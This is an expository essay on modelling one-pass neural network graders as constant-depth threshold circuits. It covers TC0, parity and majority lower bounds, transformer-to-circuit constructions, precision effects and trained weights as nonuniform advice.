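# Fixed-size circuits as models of neural network verifiers

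## Machines, circuits and what it means to check an answer

A neural network verifier, or grader, is a trained network that takes a problem and a proposed answer and accepts or rejects the answer. Some graders write out their reasoning first. Others give a verdict after a single forward pass, meaning one run from input to output through a fixed number of layers. The constant-depth circuit is a good model of this single-pass computation. It comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The model separates checks that a single-pass grader could in principle carry out from checks that are probably beyond it.

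In the permutation-tracking check, a grader receives a list of n permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects in a row, together with a claimed final order, and must decide at once whether the claim is right. Each rearrangement is an instruction such as "swap the first two" or "move the last object to the front". With three instructions this is easy. If the row starts as A B C D E, swapping the first two gives B A C D E, moving the last object to the front then gives E B A C D, and swapping the first and third gives A B E C D. A claim of A B E C D is therefore right, and the other 119 possible orders are wrong. Counting how often each instruction occurs is not enough, because the sequence matters. If the second instruction came before the first, the final order would be B E A C D. With 1,000 instructions, a person would keep the current order in mind and update it 1,000 times.

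### The verifier as a function

A verifier is a function V(x, y, c) that outputs 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). The input x is the problem, y is the proposed answer, and c is an optional certificate, which is supporting material that makes the answer easier to check. V is correct if every right answer has some certificate that makes V accept, and no certificate makes V accept a wrong answer. In the permutation-tracking check, x is the list of instructions, y is the claimed order, and c is empty.

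When c is empty, checking an answer to this problem is about as hard as solving it. There are only 120 possible final orders, so we can run 120 copies of a working verifier in parallel, one per order, and see which copy accepts. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for shallow verifiers in general, showing that a verifier that receives only the conclusion can be turned into a shallow solver. The argument works only when there are few possible answers. When there are astronomically many, running a copy for each is infeasible, and an answer may be far easier to check than to find.

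The textbook reason for caring about verifiers is this gap between checking an answer and finding one. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) illustrates it with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups, but checking 300 given names only requires looking up 44,850 pairs. By the textbook definition, an answer is easy to check if a polynomial-time program can check it, meaning one whose number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.

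This suits ordinary software but is a poor fit for a one-pass grader, because a polynomial-time program may take more steps on longer inputs. The obvious program for permutation tracking is a loop, which runs ten times as often if the list is ten times as long. A 40-layer network has the same number of layers whether the list holds ten instructions or ten thousand. Its total arithmetic does grow, since every extra piece of input adds its own column of computation, but as He and colleagues describe it, a longer input makes the circuit wider and never deeper.

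Both checks are easy in the sense that they take polynomial time, but the obvious methods for doing them differ in how much can be done at once. Checking the 300 friends takes many lookups, but no lookup depends on another, so a wide enough device can do them all at once and then confirm that every one succeeded. Permutation tracking takes less work in total, only a thousand small updates, but in the obvious method each update has to wait for the one before.

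### Circuits and threshold gates

A circuit is a set of gates wired together without loops. Each gate takes input bits or the outputs of other gates and computes one bit, and the last gate's bit is the circuit's answer. The size of the circuit is its number of gates, which measures the amount of hardware. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest chain from an input to the output. Each gate has to wait for its inputs, so depth measures the time the circuit takes when every gate computes as soon as its inputs are ready.

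Besides the familiar AND, OR and NOT gates, a circuit can use threshold gates. *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks* (2026) defines a threshold gate as having an integer weight for each input and an integer threshold. The gate outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches the threshold. For instance, a gate with weights 2, 1, 1 and threshold 3 outputs 1 when the first input and at least one of the others are 1. A majority gate is a threshold gate in which every input has weight 1 and the threshold is just above half the number of inputs.

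A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so one circuit cannot handle every length. A circuit family supplies one for each length, C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, and theorists then ask how size and depth grow along the family. Two classes of problems matter most for one-pass graders:

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can decide with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may take any number of inputs.
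- TC0 is the same with threshold gates also allowed.

"Constant" means that the depth, be it 5 or 500, is the same number for every input length.

### Parity and majority by hand

Two small problems show what threshold gates add. The first, parity, is to decide whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, and the second, majority, is to decide whether more than half the bits are 1. For 1011 both answers are yes, but for 1000 only the parity answer is yes.

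Without threshold gates, the direct way to write the majority of three bits is an OR of three AND terms: bits 1 and 2 are on, bits 1 and 3 are on, or bits 2 and 3 are on. Parity accepts exactly 100, 010, 001 and 111, and takes four terms, each of which has to mention all three bits. If a term ignored the third bit, flipping that bit would leave the term true but change the parity, so the circuit would be wrong on one of the two strings. The same reasoning holds at any length, and the number of terms grows quickly. For 21 bits, parity needs 1,048,576 terms and majority needs 352,716.

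A single threshold gate computes majority. Parity takes two layers. For three bits, the first layer has gate T1, which fires if at least one bit is on, T2, which fires if at least two are, and T3, which fires if all three are. The second layer is one gate that fires when T1 − T2 + T3 is at least 1. On 101, the first layer outputs 1, 1, 0, so the sum is 0 and the circuit rejects. On 111, it outputs 1, 1, 1, so the sum is 1 and the circuit accepts. This construction uses n + 1 gates for n bits, so 21-bit parity needs 22 gates instead of about a million terms. Parity and majority are both in TC0.

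Each added layer greatly reduces the number of gates needed to compute parity, but no fixed number of layers brings the size down to a polynomial. Furst, Saxe and Sipser showed that parity lies outside AC0, Ajtai found an independent proof in 1983, and Yao and then Håstad sharpened the bound. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) gives a proof of Håstad's version that Lean, a program for checking proofs, accepts in full. Under this bound, a circuit of depth d for parity on n bits needs a size exponential in n^(1/(d−1)). The exponent grows like n at depth 2, like the square root of n at depth 3 and like the cube root at depth 4.

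The proof fixes most of the input bits at random. On the bits still free, the function is still parity or its opposite, but small shallow circuits become much simpler. Suppose the bottom of the circuit consists of ORs of ANDs, each AND reads at most five bits, and the random choice leaves one bit in a hundred free. By Håstad's switching lemma, the chance that more than ten yes-or-no questions about single bits may be needed to determine the value of such an OR is at most about one in a thousand. A function that a few such questions can determine can be written either as an OR of small ANDs or as an AND of small ORs. Choosing the form that matches the gate above lets two layers merge into one. Repeating this reduces the circuit to a two-layer OR of small ANDs, which can't compute parity on the many bits still free because each AND would have to read all of them.

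Majority is also outside AC0, because a small AC0 circuit for majority would yield one for parity, which the parity result rules out. With constants added to its inputs, a majority gate can test whether a string has at least k ones, for any k. The number of ones is odd exactly when, for some odd k, there are at least k ones but not at least k + 1, so parity is an OR of these conditions over all odd k.

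Checks that come down to counting can look unlike either problem. *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (Tiwari, Thanvi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the player wires up sockets on boards so that energy keeps circulating after the power supply is gone. In the version where any two sockets may be joined, a puzzle is winnable exactly when there are at least twice as many sockets as boards and some board has three or more sockets. One threshold gate and a few ordinary gates can test this condition. AC0 circuits cannot, because a circuit that tests it can also compute majority. If each 1 becomes a board with three sockets and each 0 becomes a board with one, the puzzle is winnable exactly when at least half the bits are 1.

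### The larger classes

To classify permutation tracking, we need three more classes. NC1 contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates can decide in depth proportional to the logarithm of n. Permutation tracking is in NC1, though the method is less obvious than the loop. Any two successive rearrangements are equivalent to a single one, which the circuit can look up in a fixed 120-by-120 table. The circuit therefore combines neighbouring instructions in pairs, reducing 1,000 to 500, then 250, and after ten rounds to a single rearrangement, which it compares with the claim. Doubling the number of instructions adds only one round.

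L, for logarithmic space, contains the problems a program can decide using only about log n bits of working memory, though it may reread the input freely. The loop for permutation tracking fits easily because it needs seven bits to store the current order and ten more to count up to 1,000. P contains the problems a program can decide in polynomial time.

| Class | What it allows | A problem inside it |
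|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | the same, plus threshold gates | parity, majority, multiplying two binary numbers |
| NC1 | depth proportional to log n; two-input gates | permutation tracking, by combining pairs |
| L | a program with about log n bits of working memory | permutation tracking, by a loop |
| P | a program with polynomially many steps | working out the output of any given circuit |

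Each class contains the one above it:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P

TC0 lies in NC1 because a tree of two-input gates can add up n bits in logarithmic depth. NC1 lies in L because a program can evaluate a shallow circuit branch by branch, storing only its current path. L lies in P because log n bits of memory have only polynomially many settings, and a program that repeats a setting at the same place in its input will loop forever.

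The first inclusion is strict because AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. Nobody has proved any of the others strict. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an August survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), lists even the question of whether TC0 equals P as open, and a proof that permutation tracking lies outside TC0 would settle it. Old problems in this field have recently been solved quickly, so the survey's date matters. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists OpenAI's results as of October. They include a proof that randomness adds no power to logarithmic-space programs, but none of the titles on theoretical computer science announces a separation between TC0, NC1, L and P. In November Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem, but Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it supplies no technique for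 separating the traditional classes. The belief that TC0 circuits cannot track permutations is therefore still a conjecture.

All of these classes describe how resources grow with input length, so we can conclude little from them about any one length. Fortnow similarly warns that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, and that P could differ from NP while neural networks still do well on the problems people care about. For permutation tracking, ten rounds of pairing are enough for a list of 1,000, and a network with several dozen layers might have room for ten rounds. If TC0 and NC1 differ, every fixed network fails on lists beyond some length, but that length could be large.

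### Uniform and nonuniform families

The definition of a circuit family doesn't require the circuit for length 11 to resemble the circuit for length 10. If one simple program can print the circuit for any length, the family is uniform. A nonuniform family, whose circuits may be unrelated, can solve some problems that no program can. If the answer depends only on the length of the input, for example, each circuit can have the right answer built in. The chain of inclusions up to P therefore holds only for uniform families, but the parity bound applies to nonuniform AC0 families too. Work on neural networks uses both kinds. The proof in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), for example, builds the network's weights into the circuits and so gets a nonuniform family, which amounts to treating the weights as outside advice.

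### A transformer in outline

Most current graders are transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Each layer then updates all the vectors at once, in two stages.

The first stage is attention, which moves information between positions. Each position is compared with the positions it is allowed to read, and each comparison produces a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the vectors it reads. Learned matrices also transform the vectors during this stage. If a position reads only two vectors and their scores are equal, each contributes half. If one score is much larger, the average is almost a copy of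 that vector. The second stage, the feedforward layer, applies one small learned function to each vector separately.

In most language models, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input. After the final layer, the network therefore reduces the last position's vector to a number between 0 and 1 and accepts if that number is at least one half.

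An attention layer can compute majority much as a threshold gate does. If the last position gives equal weight to every bit of 1011, the average is 0.75, which is more than one half, so the network accepts after a single layer. On n bits the average can take n + 1 values, so telling them apart takes about log n bits of precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer with that much precision stays inside TC0 if it writes no intermediate text, and that one with a fixed number of bits stays inside AC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) attributes the difference to counting, which a fixed-precision network can do only up to a limit.

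In permutation tracking, the network must compute at the last position where 1,000 rearrangements lead, with only one round of averaging per layer. He and colleagues measured how far small transformers get on a version restricted to 60 of the 120 rearrangements, with lists of up to 128 steps. During training, they supplied the correct running result at every position. Networks with two layers kept track for about 8 steps, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight for about 110. Each doubling of the layers multiplied the reach by nearly four, so these networks were not making a fixed number of updates per layer.

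## How one forward pass becomes a constant-depth threshold circuit

A one-pass transformer with about log n bits of precision can compute only functions in TC0. The proof converts the network, piece by piece, into threshold circuits that give the same verdicts. The result is an upper bound, so a given network may be able to compute only a small part of TC0.

Threshold gates began as models of neurons. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a neuron as a unit that fires when enough of its inputs are active. *Constant-Depth and Subcubic-Size Threshold Circuits for Matrix Multiplication* (Parekh, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) calls circuits of such units a classic model of neural computation, studied heavily in the late twentieth century. In the 1980s Ian Parberry and Georg Schnitger, with connectionist models of the brain in mind, studied parallel machines built on threshold functions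 and showed that polynomially many processors can compute parity or sort a list in constant time. In 1987 András Hajnal, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether the number of positions where two bit strings both have a 1 is odd. They proved that circuits of majority gates need exponential size to solve it at depth 2, but only polynomial size at depth 3. A transformer works with fractions and exponentials instead of single bits, so converting one into a threshold circuit requires further argument.

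### Why the numbers have log n bits

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) allows the whole vector at each position c log n bits, where c is a constant that may be large. That is enough to store the position's own place in the list and pointers to a few other places, but once the list is long enough, no single vector can hold a copy of all of it.

Without some such limit, the model is uninformative. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, considered averages of exact fractions. If the bit at position j contributes its value divided by 2^j, the average over all positions encodes the entire input in one number. They then let the network apply any function to that number, provided the output is not much longer than the input. Such a transformer can decide every problem, including those that no program can solve.

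### Small tables and large sums

Most steps in a layer use only one or two vectors. The network scores a pair of vectors, takes the exponential of the score, divides it by a total, multiplies the result by a vector, and applies the feedforward function. Layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their spread, also uses a single vector.

A function of c log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can contain its whole table. The circuit has one AND gate for each possible input, which outputs 1 when the actual input matches it. Each output bit is an OR of the AND gates for the rows where that bit is 1. With a layer of NOT gates, the circuit has depth 3, and a ten-bit input requires 1,024 AND gates. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) used this fact in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* for functions with one output bit, and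 Merrill and Sabharwal extended it to several. The depth doesn't depend on the function's complexity, so an exponential needs no more depth than a product.

Tables would be too large for the two sums that attention takes over all n positions, one to find the total weight and one to combine the weighted vectors. A table for either sum would need a row for every combination of n numbers, so its size would grow exponentially with n.

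Threshold gates can add n numbers in constant depth. Suppose first that the numbers are whole numbers of about log n bits. A single gate can test whether their sum is at least k by giving the last bit of every number weight 1, the next bit weight 2, the next weight 4 and so on. The largest possible sum is polynomial in n, so the circuit can have a separate gate for every k and still be polynomial in size. The sum is the only k that passes its test while k + 1 fails, and two more layers of gates write out that k in binary.

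Real networks use floating-point numbers, which consist of a short number and a power of two that scales it. Merrill and Sabharwal shift each one into a long whole number, add these exactly, and keep only the leading bits of the result. The long numbers may have polynomially many bits, so their sum has too many possible values for each to have its own gate. A standard construction cuts the numbers into blocks of log n bits and adds each block separately by the method above. Each block total has at most 2 log n bits, so it can overlap only with its neighbours. The totals of the even-numbered blocks therefore don't overlap and can be joined into one long number, and those of the odd-numbered blocks into another. Adding these two numbers takes constant depth, even without threshold gates.

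### One attention head on four instructions

Consider a permutation-tracking check with four instructions: swap the first two, move the last object to the front, swap the first two, swap the first two. The claimed order follows them, and the head runs at the claim's position. It averages a value that is 1 for a swap and 0 for a move, and gives later instructions more weight. Suppose that the exponentials of its scores for the four instructions are 1, 1, 2 and 4, and that the exponential for the claim itself rounds to 0. The circuit then works in five steps:

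1. Four tables, side by side, each read the claim's vector and one instruction's vector. They output 1, 1, 2 and 4.
2. An adder combines these. Its gates for "at least 1" up to "at least 8" fire and the gate for "at least 9" does not, so the total is 8.
3. Four more tables divide each weight by 8 and multiply it by the instruction's value. They output 1/8, 0, 1/4 and 1/2.
4. A second adder outputs 7/8.
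5. A final table applies layer normalization and the feedforward function to the claim's vector and the 7/8.

With 1,000 instructions, steps 1 and 3 need 1,000 tables each and the adders become wider, but there are still five steps.

The average loses information. If the first two instructions swap places, the head still outputs 7/8 because both have a weight of 1/8, but the correct final order changes from E B A C D to A E B C D. Other heads or later layers have to distinguish the two instruction lists.

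### Stacking the layers

Every position and head runs its own copy of this circuit in parallel, so a layer's depth is 9 for the three rounds of tables plus twice the depth of the adder. Merrill and Sabharwal count a depth of 3 + (9 + 2a)L for the whole network, where L is the number of layers and a is the adder's depth. The initial 3 is for a table that turns each token and its position into a vector. If the adder had depth 10, a 40-layer network would become a circuit of depth 1,163, whether the input had ten instructions or ten thousand.

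The circuit's size is polynomial, since each layer compares at most n² pairs of vectors and each comparison needs a table with at most n^(2c) rows, but that polynomial can be enormous in practice. GPT-3, which *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses as its example of a realistic model, has vectors of 12,288 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a table for one vector would have 2^196,608 rows. The tables prove that a constant-depth circuit exists, but the circuit would be too large to build.

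### Arithmetic in place of tables

Circuits that do the arithmetic avoid these tables and also work for much longer numbers. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) allows numbers whose length in bits is any polynomial in n.

The school method for multiplying two numbers adds shifted copies of one of them, which the large adder can do. Division is harder because long division produces one digit at a time, and each digit depends on the remainder from the previous step. A circuit can instead scale the divisor x to lie between 1/2 and 1 and use the series 1/x = 1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + …, computing all the powers in parallel. Each power is a product of many numbers, so division reduces to multiplying n numbers in constant depth.

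William Hesse, Eric Allender and David Mix Barrington proved in 2002 that uniform threshold circuits can do this. The known method replaces each number with its remainders on division by many small primes. For a single prime, multiplication then becomes addition of exponents. Take the prime 5, for which the powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ leave remainders 1, 2, 4 and 3. To multiply 3 by 4 by 2, the circuit adds the exponents 3, 2 and 1 to get 6. The remainders repeat every four powers, so 6 counts as 2, and 2² gives a remainder of 4, the same as the true product, 24. The hard part is rebuilding the full product from its remainders with circuits that a simple program can describe. In *Corrigendum to "Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication"*, Hesse, Allender and Barrington (2014) retracted part of one corollary. The theorem on division stands, and Chiang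 relies on a different corollary.

The circuit uses these pieces to compute the exponential in softmax. For e³, it subtracts four copies of log 2 (about 0.693), as many as fit into 3, which leaves r = 0.2274. So e³ equals 2⁴ times e^r. The first four terms of the series 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6 + … add up to 1.2552, and multiplying by 16 gives 20.084. The true value is 20.086. Because r is always below 0.7, the error shrinks geometrically with each added term, so a number of terms proportional to the number of bits is enough. The circuit computes all the terms at once and adds them. Layer normalization needs a square root, which Chiang computes with a similar series after scaling the number to lie between 1/4 and 1.

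Addition needs a new method at this precision because the powers of two can differ so much that shifting the numbers to a common scale would produce exponentially long whole numbers. Chiang groups numbers of similar scale and adds up the largest group exactly. The remaining groups are too small to change the rounded answer unless this total lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers. In that case, the sign of the second group's total determines which way to round.

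Chiang concludes that softmax transformers with polynomially many bits of precision still lie in uniform TC0. The bound also covers transformers that compute with exact real numbers, as long as the output is never closer than 2^(−p(n)) to the boundary between accepting and rejecting, for some polynomial p. He concedes that such precision is far beyond practical use, but the result shows that a grader cannot leave TC0 just by storing more digits. The all-powerful transformers of Merrill and colleagues do not contradict this, because their power comes from applying arbitrary functions to very long numbers. Chiang allows long numbers but only ordinary arithmetic on them, while Merrill and Sabharwal allow nearly arbitrary functions but only on short numbers.

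### How the class depends on attention and precision

The earliest of these bounds was for unique hard attention, a simpler kind of attention in which a head copies only the vector with the highest score, taking the leftmost if there is a tie. Hao and colleagues proved that transformers with this kind of attention recognize only languages in AC0, even with numbers of unlimited precision.

Copying keeps the number of possible vectors small. A binary input of length n allows 2n pairs of a bit and a position. With one head per layer, a vector depends on two such pairs after the first layer, so it has at most (2n)² possible values, and at most (2n)⁴ after the second. For a fixed number of layers, the count stays polynomial in n, so a label on the order of log n bits can represent each vector. To find the highest score, the circuit checks for each position that no other position has a higher score,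 which takes only lookup tables and AND gates.

Attention heads that each copy one vector are enough for some checks. Hao and colleagues build a two-layer example that tests whether a string reads the same backwards. The first layer compares each letter with the one in the mirrored position, and the second checks for a mismatch. Such heads cannot compute majority because they cannot count.

Averaging attention divides the weight equally among the positions that tie for the highest score. Merrill and colleagues showed that this raises the bound to TC0, at least with floating-point numbers of about log n bits. They studied averaging attention because earlier work had found that attention in trained models such as RoBERTa and T5 approximates it. Merrill and Sabharwal then removed the restriction to averaging attention with their table argument, which covers softmax and any other scoring rule.

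They also made the circuits uniform, meaning that a program with about log n bits of memory can print each one. The program only needs counters for the current layer, head and position, and it can compute table entries one at a time. Because uniform TC0 lies inside L, a program with logarithmic memory can solve any problem that a one-pass transformer can. Later papers met a stricter standard, DLOGTIME uniformity, under which a program can answer any question about a single gate, such as which gates feed it, in about log n steps.

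| Attention | Precision | Upper bound | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies one position | unlimited | nonuniform AC0 | Hao and colleagues |
| averages over ties | about log n bits | nonuniform TC0 | Merrill and colleagues |
| softmax | about log n bits | log-space-uniform TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| averages over ties | exact fractions, no layer normalization | DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 | Chiang |
| softmax | polynomially many bits | DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 | Chiang |

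Constant precision lowers the class again. London and Kanade, in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025), point out that products, quotients and exponentials of constant-precision numbers can be looked up in a table of constant size. Sums over positions also become easier, because a rounded total eventually stops growing. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, repeatedly adding 1 stops at 256, because the format has no 257 and rounds it back down. A network that adds this way cannot distinguish 300 ones from 3,000, and AC0 circuits can simulate it. Hard attention is therefore less artificial than it looks, and according to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), Jerad and colleagues showed that limits on hard-attention transformers also apply to softmax transformers with fixed precision.

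This result depends on when rounding happens. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, describe a fixed-precision model that rounds every value except the sums inside attention and can still compute majority. Real hardware falls between the two conventions. It often accumulates sums in a 32-bit format, where repeatedly adding 1 stops increasing the total only at 16,777,216, more than most inputs require. TC0 therefore seems the better description for realistic input lengths.

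Experiments support this. Altabaa and colleagues trained small softmax transformers on strings of 8 to 32 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 256. The networks learned majority and still computed it on strings longer than those in training, which a hard-attention model would not predict. This shows that training can exploit the averaging in soft attention, although success at length 256 cannot settle a question about all lengths.

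*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* instead criticizes the assumption that precision grows at all, and argues that width and depth growing with log n would fit real models much better. The upper bound still holds if width grows, but not if depth does, because the derivation above needs a fixed number of layers.

Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can compute everything in TC0 if their vectors may grow polynomially long, but *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* conjectures that they cannot if their vectors have only about log n bits in total. Attention compares about n² pairs of positions in each layer, so the work a fixed network does is bounded by one fixed power of n, while TC0 also contains circuits with n¹⁰ or n¹⁰⁰ gates. The conjecture would fail only if circuits of one fixed polynomial size were enough for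 the whole class. A grader can perform a check only if the check is in TC0, but that may not be sufficient, even if training would find the right weights whenever they exist.

### The parallelism tradeoff

The parallelism that puts transformers in TC0 also makes them fast to train. A recurrent network, an older design, reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory at each step. This suits permutation tracking, because the network can apply each permutation in turn. But training it on 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 memory updates in sequence. A transformer processes all 1,000 positions at once in each layer, so it can use many processors at the same time.

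Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture that parallelizes as well as the transformer will have similar limits. If so, the parallelism that made very large models practical also restricts how much serial work they can do in one pass. Their proof covers only transformers, and it rules out permutation tracking only if TC0 is smaller than NC1, which is believed but unproved. They also suggest, without evidence, that the restriction might help learning by ruling out needlessly complicated solutions.

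The tradeoff may also be less severe than it sounds. An architecture whose depth grew with log n could track permutations by combining them in pairs, and would still run almost entirely in parallel. If the usual conjecture holds, the proof rules out tracking them with a fixed number of layers. The proof also assumes that the network writes nothing before its verdict. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their setup excludes models that read back their own output, because those models must generate tokens one at a time.

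## Trained weights as an advice string

The TC0 bound holds for any weights, but two graders with the same layers and different weights can perform very different checks. Almost all the computation that goes into a grader happens before it grades its first answer. Complexity theorists model the results of such earlier computation as advice, which is extra information that a program is given and does not have to compute.

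### Programs with advice

An advice string may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. In Beame's (2008) lecture notes, a program receives the pair (x, αₙ), where x is an input of length n and αₙ is the advice string for that length. The definition does not limit the time needed to find αₙ. P/poly is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can decide with advice of polynomial length.

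P/poly is also exactly the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can decide. To turn circuits into advice, let αₙ describe the circuit Cₙ by listing each gate's type and inputs. The list takes about 2s log s bits for s two-input gates, and the program evaluates the gates in order.

A program with an advice string can be converted into circuits. Suppose the program takes T steps on a Turing machine, a simple computer that keeps its data in a row of cells and changes one cell per step. Writing out the row after each step, one below the other, gives a grid of T rows and about T columns. The content of each cell depends only on that cell and its two neighbours in the row above, so a small group of gates can compute it, and the same group works everywhere in the grid. The circuit needs about T² copies of this group, which is polynomial if T is. The advice bits can be wired into the top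 row as constants because they depend only on the input length, and Cₙ only receives inputs of length n.

A circuit built this way has a depth of about T, so it doesn't model a one-pass grader. Nonuniform TC0 is the class that fits such a grader.

### An undecidable problem with tiny circuits

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts. We can number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write each number n in unary, as a string of n ones. The problem is then to accept the string of n ones exactly when program n halts, and to reject any string that contains a zero. No program can solve this problem, because such a program could be used to determine whether any given program halts.

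The circuits, however, are trivial. In Aalto University's *CS-E4530 Computational Complexity Theory / Lecture 15*, Cₙ is a single AND of all the inputs if program n halts, and otherwise a circuit that always outputs 0. For every n, one of these two circuits is correct, and one bit of advice is enough to pick it. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the problem is therefore even in nonuniform AC0. The definition requires only that the correct circuits exist, even though no program could print them all.

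### Replacing randomness with advice

Advice can also replace random bits. BPP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can decide using random bits, with an error probability of at most, say, one in four on every input. In 1978 Leonard Adleman proved that every problem in BPP has polynomial-size circuits.

In the version of the proof that Lyuu (2009) teaches, the circuit for inputs of n bits runs the program 12(n + 1) times with separate random bits and takes the majority verdict. For ten-bit inputs, that means 132 runs. By a standard bound on repeated trials, the majority has at most an e^(−11) chance of being wrong on any one input, or about 1 in 60,000. There are 1,024 inputs of this length, so the chance that a sequence of random bits gives a wrong verdict on at least one of them is below 2%. More than 98% of sequences therefore give the right verdict on every input, and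 any of these can serve as the advice. The same argument works at every length, because 2ⁿ inputs times an error of e^(−(n+1)) is always less than 1.

The argument also works at constant depth. The runs do not depend on one another, so a shallow circuit can perform them all at once, and the majority vote takes one more threshold gate. Any problem that constant-depth threshold circuits can decide with random bits can therefore also be decided by such circuits with well-chosen constants instead.

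Adleman's proof shows that good advice exists but doesn't give an efficient way to find it. Nearly every sequence works, but the obvious way to confirm that a particular one does is to test it on all 2ⁿ inputs. An efficient construction would make BPP equal to P, which Lyuu called unlikely. Most theorists now expect that BPP does equal P, a view also found in the lecture notes *Non Uniform Computation*. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) counts the result OpenAI proved for logarithmic-space programs among the great derandomization conjectures short of P = BPP, and adds that its truth was never in serious doubt. If P equals BPP, a polynomial-time program can solve the same problems without Adleman's advice.

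### Fortnow's change of mind

In Computational Complexity's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), Lance Fortnow writes that he long considered advice a technicality that rarely helped in practice. Neural networks led him to give it a much larger role. Developers run a long optimization to set a network's weights before anyone uses it, and the network then computes with those weights. Fortnow treats the weights as the nonuniform part of a circuit. As technology improves, developers train larger networks with new weights, and he regards these networks as further circuits.

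For a grader, training is a compute-intensive search for advice, and the weights are the advice. The larger model that later replaces the grader is the next circuit in the family, and its weights need not resemble the old ones.

Fortnow uses TC0 as a rough model of these networks. When he wrote, nobody had proved that nonuniform TC0 circuits fail on even one problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose answers an exponential-time program can check. He would still find it incredibly surprising if such circuits could solve everything in P. But he concludes from recent AI that the circuits are "far more powerful than we would ever have expected".

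The success of neural networks is good evidence that shallow circuits with well-chosen constants can do a lot. It is weaker evidence for nonuniformity itself, because a training program found the constants. Fortnow says in his December 2026 post in Computational Complexity that we have no real idea why neural nets have the power they do.

A reader of the 2025 post raised a different objection, that each new frontier model seems to have more layers than the last. Fortnow conceded that asymptotic theory is hard to match with real systems. He had the impression that developers had begun to prefer shallower and wider networks, though "shallow" still meant hundreds of layers. The objection matters if the family is a sequence of models. If the number of layers keeps growing as the inputs grow, each model would still be within the TC0 bound on its own, but the sequence would not be a constant-depth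 family.

### What 8 billion weights can store

A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits of advice. The crudest way to use them is to store a truth table with one verdict for every possible input. The table would fit for inputs of up to 36 bits, which require 2³⁶ entries, or about 6.9 × 10¹⁰, but 37-bit inputs would require about 1.37 × 10¹¹ entries, more than the weights can hold.

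No encoding lets the weights represent every function of 37 bits. Each setting of the weights gives one function, so the model can compute at most 2^(1.28 × 10¹¹) different functions. There are 2^(1.37 × 10¹¹) functions of 37 bits, so the model can compute fewer than one in 2^(9 billion) of them. At 36 bits, the weights have enough capacity for a full table, but this doesn't establish that a real network's arithmetic could retrieve every stored bit.

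Merrill and Sabharwal give 30,000 as a typical number of distinct tokens. With that vocabulary, the model could store a verdict for each of the 900 million two-token inputs, but not for each of the 27 trillion three-token inputs.

In the permutation-tracking check, four instructions and a claimed order allow 120⁵ inputs, or about 25 billion, and a table of all the answers fits in the weights. A fifth instruction raises the number of inputs to 3 trillion. A table for 1,000 instructions would be far too large, so a grader that is reliable on lists of that length must have a rule in its weights. The rule can be small. The 120-by-120 table behind the pairing method has 14,400 entries of seven bits, or about 100,000 bits, and works for lists of any length. The model has over a million times the storage it needs for this check, but it may lack depth.

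Weights with unlimited digits would remove the storage limit. In *Analog computation via neural networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) found that recurrent networks with real-valued weights, running for polynomial time, have the same power as nonuniform circuits of polynomial size, the class P/poly. A real number can hold an endless advice string in its binary digits, and the network can read them one at a time. If a weight begins 0.011 in binary, doubling it gives 0.11, so the first digit was 0. Doubling again gives 1.1, so the next digit was 1, and the network subtracts the 1 and continues. If the nth digit recorded whether program n halts, the network could solve the unary halting problem for input n with about n doublings. In exponential time it could read out a whole truth table, so with suitable weights it could decide any language.

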